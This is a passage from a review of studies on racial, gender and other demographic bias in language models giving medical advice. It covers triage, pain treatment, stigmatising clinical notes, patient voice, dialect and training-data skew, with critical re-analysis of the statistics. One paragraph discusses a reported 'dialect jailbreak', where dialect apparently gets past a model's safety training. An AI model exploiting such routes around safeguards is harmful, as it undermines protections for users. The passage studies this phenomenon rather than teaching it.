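None of the ten models diagnosed depression in any of the 720 answers about white women, so they must have diagnosed it in about half of those about white men. Among men, Black patients had about half the odds of white patients of being diagnosed with depression (an odds ratio of 0.48), so the whole excess for Black patients came from women. Models from five developers rarely agree this completely on ambiguous cases. The pattern may be genuine, but matching the wrong clinical text to some patients would also produce it. The vignettes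 are public, so someone could check. Until then, the exact sizes of the differences should be treated with caution. McCalla and colleagues also warn that forcing a single diagnosis may have made the differences look larger than they would in ordinary use.

### Triage and radiology

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) used a public set of real triage records from 205 emergency patients. They removed records with mostly missing data and made twelve copies of each remaining record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then rated the 2,280 versions from 1 (needs immediate life-saving care) to 5 (not urgent). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024 or early 2025.

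GPT-4o mini had the widest gap. It gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two-thirds of a level for identical symptoms. Llama's differences were also statistically significant, but the groups it rated most and least urgent were only 0.06 of a level apart. Gemini and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

The differences between groups run opposite to what you would expect from a model that had learned the disparities in human care. Lee and colleagues describe white men as the least prioritised group in every model, but their averages show this for only three of the seven, counting a tie with Asian men in Claude 3 Sonnet.

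Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the differences. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. But some racial differences remained significant in both GPT-4o models, and the reasoning improved triage accuracy little or not at all.

Step-by-step reasoning also seemed to help in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. The models diagnosed 286 puzzle cases from the journal *Radiology*, once from written descriptions of the scans and once from the images. A basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, a second told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a third asked it to think step by step. There were ten significant differences in accuracy by race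 or sex with the basic prompt, four with the repeated diagnosis and none with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten racial differences and higher in one.

These counts are weak evidence of bias. The researchers did not correct for making 288 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about as many significant results as the 14 they found. The fall from ten to zero is more interesting, but the comparisons overlap. If a model happens to do badly on the Black versions of the cases, that alone can produce three significant differences, against the white, Asian and Hispanic versions. The gaps were also small, with GPT-5's accuracy on the written cases staying between 80.5% and 82.3% for every group and prompt.

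### Pain treatment

Recent models have shown the least bias in treating pain, even though human clinicians show disparities there. The older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 did treat groups differently by race and gender in a 2021 test using Q-Pain, a set of pain cases designed to detect such bias. But a study by Cameron Young and colleagues, published online in September 2024, found no such differences in GPT-4 and Gemini. According to Young and Matthews (a different Young), the team rewrote 40 real hospital cases of abdominal, back, head or muscle pain for every combination of race and sex. Neither trait affected the models' pain ratings, their choice of opioid or the dose. The team did not measure how much the models' answers varied from run to run, so it is unclear how small a bias the study could have detected.

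Young and Matthews ran a much larger audit in November 2026. They began with four small open models and six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The pilot cases included the patient's own pain score, which the models copied in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit built on those cases would have found no bias because the models weren't assessing the pain themselves. So the researchers replaced the score with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

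For the main part, they tested 24 configurations of 17 models between 5 and 7 November, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The panel included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, and several open models, the newest of which was Beam, released by Reflection AI in October 2026. Most of the configurations, 17 of the 24, also answered 50 Q-Pain cases written by a clinician. They rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10, said whether they would offer an opioid and chose a low or high dose. There were eight patients for each case, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, and the researchers calculated

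difference = answer for this patient − answer for the white man

for the same case and, where the service allowed it, the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in a model's output. They then averaged the differences within each case, so that fifty cases counted as fifty pieces of evidence however many times they ran each one.

This produced 1,386 comparisons. Twenty-five were significant at the usual 5% level, but none remained significant after a correction that limits the share of false alarms across the whole study. Six remained significant under a narrower correction, applied separately to the seven comparisons for each outcome in each configuration. All six favoured Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than white men's, with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, it also offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10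 percentage points more often. Beam rated Black women's pain about 0.17 points higher, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B rated it about 0.16 points higher.

Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. An equivalence test checks whether the plausible range of each difference fits inside a margin small enough to ignore. The evidence of equivalence is convincing for pain ratings. Of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases, 237 were within a quarter of a point of zero, while a change generally has to be about two points to matter to patients with chronic pain.

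The evidence on opioids is less precise. Only 170 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid could be shown to be within 5 percentage points, and the margin had to be widened to 16 points to include them all. The audit therefore narrowly rules out a gap as wide as the 17 points between Black and white patients with broken limbs in the emergency-room study, but some models could have a gap half that size. For the six acute-pain cases, even a difference of 20 points is possible. The offers also had little room to vary, because nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered an opioid to the white man at least 95% of the time, and the clinician's own answer in all 50 cases was to offer one. The audit would not have detected a model that denied opioids to Black patients only in borderline cases.

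Young and Matthews also expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels concealed. A model trained to be careful about race might respond carefully to the words "Black woman" but not to the name Lakisha Washington. They predicted lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for Black and Hispanic names, but no model showed that pattern. The slight tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher was weaker with names, appearing in 12 of 17 configurations, compared with 15 for labels.

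The names produced one apparent bias, in the six acute-pain cases. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, rated everyone else's pain slightly higher than the white man's. But the white man appeared under two names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them. Other patients' ratings were 0.13 points above Greg Baker's and only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model favours women and minorities. The numbers are small and the researchers did not test the difference formally, but it shows how easily the effect of one name can be mistaken for an effect of race.

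Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. One configuration gave the white man the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. The same Gemma model recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial service ran it than when the researchers ran a compressed copy on their own computer.

The audit has other limits. It used one prompt wording and required short answers in a fixed format. The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first part. The three proprietary models were small, inexpensive ones, so the audit doesn't cover the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

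### Chatbots in public use

Most of these tests queried the models through programming interfaces, without the hidden instructions and other settings of a finished product. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an assistant that gives health advice to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes its first independent safety evaluation, published that February. The researchers tested 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for 960 answers, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

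ChatGPT recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies, but race, gender and access to care had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). When the case included someone playing down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold. A test with 960 answers can easily detect an effect of that size, but it could miss a demographic difference of a few percentage points.

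In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the public websites of seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to ask which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. They described children who differed in one trait and stated that everything else was equal. They wrote six versions of each comparison, on subjects such as diet, sleep and family history, and took the majority answer from three runs.

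When both children had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the chatbots picked the low-income child as being at higher risk in 40 of 42 decisions and called the risk equal in the other two. When the children differed by race, DeepSeek and Gemini picked the Black child over the white child in all six versions, GLM in five, and Claude, Grok and Qwen in four, while ChatGPT called the risk equal in all six.

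This study measures something different from the others. In the United States, obesity is more common among Black children and among poor children, so a chatbot that picks the Black child or the poorer child may just be reporting a base rate. But everything else in the question is supposed to be equal. If income affects weight through food, exercise and sleep, and the two children don't differ in any of these, much of the reason for picking the poorer child disappears. How much depends on how literally one reads "equal", and careful doctors could disagree about the right answer. The study doesn't show that a chatbot would advise the two families differently.

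Two paediatric doctors found no stigmatising language in the chatbots' answers about a child whose race and income the prompt did not mention. They checked only these answers, so their review is weak evidence of how the chatbots wrote about race.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies varied different traits, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. The largest shifts in the emergency cases were for homeless, bisexual and transgender patients, while the pain audit varied only race and sex, so both results can be true. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage study in which Jarrett and colleagues compared models' priorities with what later happened to the patients. Mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age or frequent visits to the emergency department led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance status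 did not.

If the eating-disorder results are even roughly right, though, race can't be harmless everywhere. Those cases were ambiguous, so the models had several defensible diagnoses to choose from. In the pain audit, by contrast, the clinical case accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, which left little for a label to influence. Under Bayes' rule, a model with exaggerated base rates would be influenced more by a label when the symptoms are ambiguous. The dizziness study is consistent with this explanation.

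The answer format can also exaggerate or hide small differences. When a model has to name one diagnosis, or pick one of two children, a slight leaning can decide the answer. If it considers depression 51% likely for one patient and 49% likely for another, it will give them different diagnoses. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, a slight leaning may disappear when the model rounds to a whole number. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions in which switching from rating applicants to ranking them had about as large an effect as the applicants' names.

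The choice of comparison patient can also change the result. Omar and colleagues compared each patient who had a demographic label with one who had none, while Young and Matthews used a white man as the comparison. If models respond to the mere presence of a label, that response will appear as bias in the first design but cancel out in the second, where both patients are labelled.

Random variation explains only some of the conflict. An earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Other researchers have found that models change between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when the prompt stays the same, so a flip rate near 10% could be noise. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the same question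 did. But random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out over hundreds of cases. They can't easily produce a consistent rise in mental health referrals for one group, so the main results of the *Nature Medicine* study need another explanation.

Young and Matthews suggest that later training has removed the most direct forms of this bias from newer models, at least for short and simple tasks. The pain studies, which run from GPT-2 and GPT-3 to the models of 2026, fit this explanation. The other evidence fits less well. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o on the emergency cases. Among the models tested on eating disorders, the racial gap in depression diagnoses was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest, and largest in Mistral Large, one of the strongest.

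One model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, was used in both the eating-disorder and the pain tests. In the eating-disorder test, it was among the ten models that diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients with the same symptoms. In the pain audit, it offered an opioid to every patient of every race, and its pain ratings for Black and white men differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Because both results come from the same model, a newer generation of model can't explain the contrast between them, but the task, the ambiguity of the cases and the form of the answer could.

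## What happens when the trait is only implied?

A hospital worried about such effects could delete race and sex from every record before giving it to a model. The model would still have much of the same information, because many other details in a record vary with a patient's race and sex.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on past decisions to predict who should get a painkiller, using only the notes *X*, with race removed. If every patient is either Black or white, the most accurate prediction is

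P(drug | *X*) = P(white | *X*) × P(drug | *X*, white) + P(Black | *X*) × P(drug | *X*, Black)

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 80% of eligible white patients and 50% of eligible Black patients. If the rest of the notes make it 80% likely that a patient is Black, the model predicts a 56% chance that the patient got the drug (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%). If they make it 20% likely, the prediction is 74%. This 18-point difference is more than half of the doctors' 30-point gap, although the model was never given anyone's race.

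### Recovering race from redacted notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much clinical notes reveal about a patient's race. They took 4.2 million nursing notes about nearly 58,000 patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York, and removed words such as "Black", "African-American", "white" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that hinted at race. They then trained several classifiers to tell Black patients from white ones from the redacted notes.

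The best classifier had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An AUC of 0.83 means that, given one random Black patient and one random white patient, the classifier rated the Black patient as more likely to be Black 83% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Some clues were medical conditions that are more common in Black patients, including sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure. Other clues depended on what the nurses noticed or how they saw the patient. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. In Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. Removing the 25 most revealing words for each race from the Boston notes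 lowered the score only to 0.73.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. They conclude that human experts can't detect what the models detect. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so it would have done no better than the physicians on those ten. Its best scores also came from combining all the notes from a patient's stay, while the physicians judged single notes.

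Recovering race does no harm by itself, so the researchers simulated a biased treatment. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults, randomly assigned an invented condition to half of the patients, and simulated doctors who treated it less often in Black patients. A simple model trained on the redacted notes and these decisions reproduced about a third of the bias: its gap in treatment rates was 3 points when the doctors' was 10, and nearly 10 when the doctors' was 30. The treatment decisions were artificial and the model was far simpler than a chatbot, but the experiment shows that redaction doesn't stop a model from learning a biased practice.

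### Wording left by earlier clinicians

Rewording a case to imply a trait can add or drop a symptom, so if a model then changes its answer, the new answer may be correct for the reworded case. Experiments that only swap a label, such as "white" for "Black", mostly avoid this problem because they leave the clinical facts unchanged.

The problem already arises with stigmatising language, meaning wording in a record that casts doubt on, blames or disparages patients. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) searched 13 million notes from an American health system for a short list of terms that undermine a patient's credibility, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", and found them in 0.82% of notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic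 Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites a study that found any stigmatising language in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* examined 54,936 hospital admission notes and found expressions of doubt in most of them. The definitions behind these higher figures probably include much routine phrasing, such as "denies" and "complains".

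Beach and colleagues found that the odds of a credibility-undermining term were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients, after adjusting for factors such as insurance, department and mental illness. For Asian patients they were 15% lower. Fewer than 1% of notes contained such a term, so the excess for Black patients is only about two notes in a thousand. But a patient may have dozens of notes, and much of their text is reused. Chen and colleagues report that clinicians type only about 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and import or copy most of the rest, so a remark casting doubt on a patient can stay in the record for a long time. Terms such as "drug-seeking" were less common in notes about Black patients, which runs against the stereotype in the chest-pain example.

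*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what models recommend. Clinicians wrote a neutral vignette for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition with no objective test. They made up to 21 substitutions in each, seven expressing doubt, seven blame and seven contempt. For example, "Still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose one of four treatment options for each of 128 demographic variants of each text. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100.

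All nine models tended towards less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language, though some hardly changed for some conditions. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the average, and more sentences shifted it further. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. This fits the weak effects of race in Young and Matthews's pain audit, and it suggests how racial bias could reach a model that ignores racial labels. If clinicians express more doubt about Black patients and the model gives doubted patients less care, Black patients will get less care on average.

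Huang and colleagues say that they changed only the framing and kept all objective clinical parameters identical. In their published vignettes, the vital signs and laboratory results do match, but other details a doctor would consider differ. In the neutral sickle cell case, the patient had trouble getting to an appointment and couldn't refill a prescription. In the stigmatising version, he "no-showed" and has been "poorly compliant". The neutral patient is "in obvious distress", while the other "appears to be in distress" and has been swearing at a nurse. The neutral note also includes his 8 to 10 pain crises a year and his usual need for opioids to treat them, where the stigmatising note has "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". A careful reader could reasonably draw different conclusions about how the patient is doing and what has worked before.

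This probably accounts for some of the effect, but not all. Language of doubt lowered treatment scores the most, and many of those substitutions only replace a neutral verb with "claims" or "insists". It is less clear how a model should treat such a word. The clinician who wrote "claims" had met the patient and may have had a reason for doubt, so the word could be weak evidence. But if clinicians doubt Black patients more readily, the word is weaker evidence about them than about other patients, and a model that gives it the same weight in every note will repeat the clinicians' bias. A lower score isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the scores measure how intensive the care was.

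For each condition, the researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model. Letting the model reason at length reduced the effect without removing it, and asking it to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding helped less. They conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language. But Chen and colleagues found that Gemma 2 could sort stigmatising sentences from neutral ones without any examples, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Those sentences already contained suspicious words, which made the task easier. Rewriting may also have helped less because the instructions told the model to preserve every clinically relevant fact. The rewritten note would still mention a missed appointment, and the reason for it was already missing from the original.

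### The patient's own voice

Patients who consult a chatbot describe their illness in their own words, which can suggest their class or culture. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 cases from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had a Gemini model retell each one in three voices: a clinician's, a patient's with a focus on money and work, and a patient's with a focus on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. None of the retellings stated the patient's race or income. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the exam questions.

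Average accuracy fell from 63.5% for the clinical voice to 54.6% for the voice of financial strain and 53.1% for the cultural voice. Every model did worse on both patient voices, and the drop was no smaller for larger models. In one dementia case, the clinical version included the words "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version, the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes the visual hallucinations he had denied.

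Besides the change in voice, the patient versions were more than twice as long, only about half gave the age as a number, and most added at least one relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues tested each difference separately and found that the gap was no larger for longer retellings or for those with more added content. Missing ages explained a little of the gap, which was 8.5 points where both patient versions gave a numeric age, compared with 9.6 overall. In the 106 questions where both versions gave the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was 6.5 points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 10.5.

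In 84 of the retellings about financial strain, the Gemini model had by mistake pasted the whole original case after the patient's story, so no original fact could be missing. Models still did 6.8 points worse on these than on the clinical retellings. Three doctors also reviewed the retellings of 100 cases and found no lost or altered facts.

These checks make it unlikely that lost facts explain most of the gap, but they don't show that the voice alone causes it. Singh and colleagues generated the patient versions with a much higher randomness setting than the clinical ones, and they did not produce a neutral retelling at the same setting and length. The voices are also a language model's imitation of how poor or traditional people talk. The doctors rated the cultural voice the least realistic, so the gap might be smaller or larger for real patients.

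The table compares remedies for the 11 models that could carry out all of them.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract facts into a fixed form first | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
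| Rewrite as a clinical note first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The fixed form narrowed the gap by making the answers worse for every voice, especially the clinical one. Rewriting narrowed it as much and raised accuracy for the patient voices. Rewriting may have worked better here than in *Artificial Intolerance* because the model could drop the added material about work and family without losing any medical information. Its serious drawback is that about a third of the rewritten patient accounts stated an age that the patient had not given as a number, and between a fifth and a third contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose.

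### Typing style, tone and gender cues

Changing only the characters in a message is the best way to avoid changing its facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made some of their nine alterations to patients' messages this way, using simple text rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to change the capitals. For the others, they used a small Llama model to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more uncertain or more "colorful". Extra spaces and typos represented patients with little computer experience or limited English, and uncertain language represented patients with health anxiety. The messages concerned cancer care or came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The researchers used GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med to decide whether the patient should manage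 at home, come in for a visit or get further resources such as a test.

All of these changes made the advice on managing at home less stable. The increases below are relative to the unaltered messages and averaged across the four models.

| Change to the message | Increase in changed advice (points) |
|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Typos | 7.0 |
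| Exclamation marks | 6.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |

Extra spaces can't add or remove a symptom, so at least that part of the instability isn't caused by clinical differences. The effect of the tone changes is harder to separate from clinical differences, because they made messages up to 15% longer, and a patient who "kind of" has chest pain has arguably reported a different symptom from one who has chest pain.

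If adding extra spaces disturbs the advice almost as much as changing a man to a woman, much of the apparent gender effect may be general sensitivity to small changes in the text. That sensitivity can still be unfair, since the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones after the researchers added extra spaces.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 original and altered cases to the same kinds of model and to 36 medical students. They report that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, or how well the decision on the original case predicts the decision on the altered one.

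Mutual information is low whenever someone almost always gives the same answer, and the models hardly ever recommended managing at home. A model that recommended it in 2% of cases and never changed its answer would score 0.14 bits, while a student who recommended it in half of cases and changed one decision in ten would score 0.53 and look more stable. The comparison with students is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than the direct counts of changed advice. All the models in both studies are also several generations old.

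### The language of the prompt

A patient's language can suggest where they live. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described one patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The patient was 38 and had had two weeks of headache with blurred vision and nausea, symptoms that could mean a tension headache or dangerous pressure in the skull. The model rated the severity almost the same in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, but it sent the patient to the emergency room more often in some languages than in others.

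| Language | No location given | Patient said to be in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Wong argues that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. When an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the emergency rate fell from 30% to 7%, and for Mumbai it fell to zero. To check that the Japanese version hadn't lost any facts, Wong had the model translate it into English and assess it again. The rate rose to 37%, close to the original English prompt's rate, so a missing symptom can't explain the Japanese version's rate of zero.

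The inferred country can't be the whole explanation either. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating the location should have made the languages agree, but the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. One guess is that a Chinese speaker in the United States suggests a traveller without a regular doctor. The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, and no native speakers or medical professionals independently checked the translations. Advice suited to Japan may also be right for a patient in Tokyo. The risk is to a Japanese speaker in Chicago, so asking where the patient is would be a sensible first step.

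### Dialect, stated identity and the choice of cue

A model may respond quite differently to a user who says they are Black than to one who writes in African American English. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two outside medicine in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and in others the instruction was in dialect. Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white, but the difference almost disappeared when the instruction was in dialect instead.

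Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past safety training. But in their counts, most of the effect seems to come from stated identities making Gemma less compliant. About 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user's stated identity was Black and 848 times when it was white or Singaporean. With no stated identity, it evaded 116 times for African American English, 16 for Singaporean English, and 95 for standard English. So Singaporean English made Gemma more compliant than standard English did, but African American English didn't. Dialect isn't necessarily harmless, though. Earlier experiments by Hofmann and colleagues found that models made negative judgments of dialect speakers that they did not express about openly identified Black people.

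*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared cues on a much larger scale, with 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. The health prompts described a symptom and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or white through a stated label, a first name, earlier chats or, for Black users, African American English. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

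For each prompt, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue. They then checked whether different cues for Black users moved the same prompts in the same direction, where a correlation of 1 would mean complete agreement. Names from different lists correlated at 0.99, names and stated labels at 0.84, and dialect and the other cues at only 0.49. The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled, since Black and white versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98.

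Some of this pattern may come from the method. Names and labels both appeared in a short note before the question, while dialect changed the question itself. The results for names also averaged over hundreds of names, while each question had only one dialect version, so random variation would lower the dialect correlation more. Random variation can't so easily explain why, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An audit using only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues about a third of the time. Names usually showed little difference between Black and white users, much as in the pain audit.

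Tonneau and colleagues then asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 and Llama identified over 99% of users with a stated Black identity as Black, but only 10% and 15% of those writing in dialect. OLMo never guessed that a dialect user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers by 4% to 8%, depending on the task, the largest dialect effect of any model. It may have been reacting to the grammar or the reading level, which also predicted the answers in all nine combinations. If so, an auditor who asked the model about race would find no stereotype about Black patients, even though people who write in the dialect get different advice.

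## How do the associations get past the filtering of training data?

Models probably learn most of these associations during pretraining, from text that contains nothing offensive. Data filters check each document separately for abuse, obscenity or poor writing. They miss the skew because it comes from how often millions of acceptable documents mention each group alongside a disease, and no single document shows it.

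### How word counts become predictions

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text. Take all the passages that mention a disease *d* and then state the patient's group. Let *p*(*g* | *d*) be the share of them that name group *g*, and *q*(*g* | *d*) the probability that the model gives to *g* at that point. Training tries to reduce the average error

loss = −Σ *p*(*g* | *d*) × log *q*(*g* | *d*)

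where the sum runs over all the groups. The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the best prediction is whatever share the text contains. The number of people in each group who really have the disease doesn't appear in the formula.

The proportions in the text can be misleading even when every sentence is true, because writers don't state everyone's race equally often. Suppose 1,000 articles each describe one patient with a disease, and 200 of the patients are Black and 800 are white. If the writers state the race of 60% of the Black patients and 10% of the white ones, the articles identify 120 patients as Black and 80 as white. When a model that learns from these articles generates a patient's race, the patient will be Black 60% of the time, although only 20% of the real patients were. If the model always chooses the most likely word, the patient will be Black every time.

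The same text may also contain the correct prevalence figures, which a model could in principle use instead. But when Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider prevalence, the patients it invented barely changed.

### Counting diseases and groups in training text

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real training text has such a skew by searching RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training text of Meta's first Llama model. The study recorded any race or gender word within 50 words of a mention of the 18 conditions that Zack and colleagues had used. About 43% of the disease mentions had a gender word nearby, but only 8% had a race word. The table shows how the race words divided among the four largest groups. The population figures for Black, white and Asian people exclude those who are also Hispanic.

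| Group | Share of race words near a disease | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 46% | 12% |
| White | 38% | 58% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 19% |
| Asian | 6% | 6% |

Relative to their share of the population, Black people were mentioned near these diseases almost six times as often as white people. Some of this gap is legitimate, since several of the conditions are more common in Black Americans. But Black people were still over-represented for every condition except hepatitis B when the researchers compared the text with the real prevalence of each disease. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers treat white patients as the default and mention race mainly when a patient isn't white, as in the example of the 1,000 articles. They also warn that some of the matches must refer to colours, since the search could not separate the two meanings of words like "black".

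The counts do not predict GPT-4's behaviour very well. Black people were slightly over-represented near mentions of high blood pressure in the text, but hugely over-represented among GPT-4's invented patients with the condition. Hispanic people were under-represented near mentions of tuberculosis in the text but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. The text mentioned women near rheumatoid arthritis less often than their real share of patients would suggest, but 97% of GPT-4's invented patients with the disease were women.

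Hansen and colleagues propose that the mismatch might arise because a model learns a strong association from a small part of the text, or reaches it through an intermediate idea, for instance by linking race to poverty and poverty to illness. The mismatch could also arise because RedPajama is only a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published.

A better test uses models whose training text is known. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, counted words for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders in the Pile, another public collection. It then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. The researchers wrote ten sentence patterns, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", filled in each group, and ranked the groups by the score the model gave each version.

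They compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. Comparable national figures on prevalence existed for only 15 of the 89 diseases. Tau between the models' rankings and those based on these figures was close to zero for Pythia and Mamba models of every size, for both race and gender. The models' rankings usually matched those from the Pile better than they matched real prevalence, especially for gender.

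The detailed results in *Cross-Care* don't support the further claim in its introduction that the models' scores align with the text whatever the size of the model. The racial group ranked first generally differed between the models and the text. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas Indigenous people held that position in the text for 86 of the 89. The larger models followed the text's gender pattern less closely than the smaller ones, and the match was no better for diseases mentioned more often in the text.

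The near-zero match with prevalence is also hard to interpret for race. The national figures are rates per 10,000 people, and Indigenous Americans often have the highest rate, but text that accurately reflected American patients would usually mention white patients most, because white people are the majority. Similarly, the correct way to complete the sentence about who patients "usually" are is with the largest group of patients, not the group at highest risk. This problem is much smaller for sex, because there are about as many men as women, and the models' rankings still did not match actual prevalence.

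*Cross-Care* also tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of the time and found no tau above 0.35. Further training on medical text changed some of the rankings but didn't bring them closer to the real figures.

Both studies found that the text was skewed, but towards different racial groups. White was the most frequently mentioned race for 87 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, while Black was the most mentioned overall in RedPajama. The studies used different texts and word lists, and may also have had different numbers of false matches, such as "white blood cells" being counted as a mention of white patients. The *Cross-Care* team tried software that could tell the two apart, but it needed too much computing power for a collection of that size. The racial totals will remain rough until somebody repeats the counts with such software.

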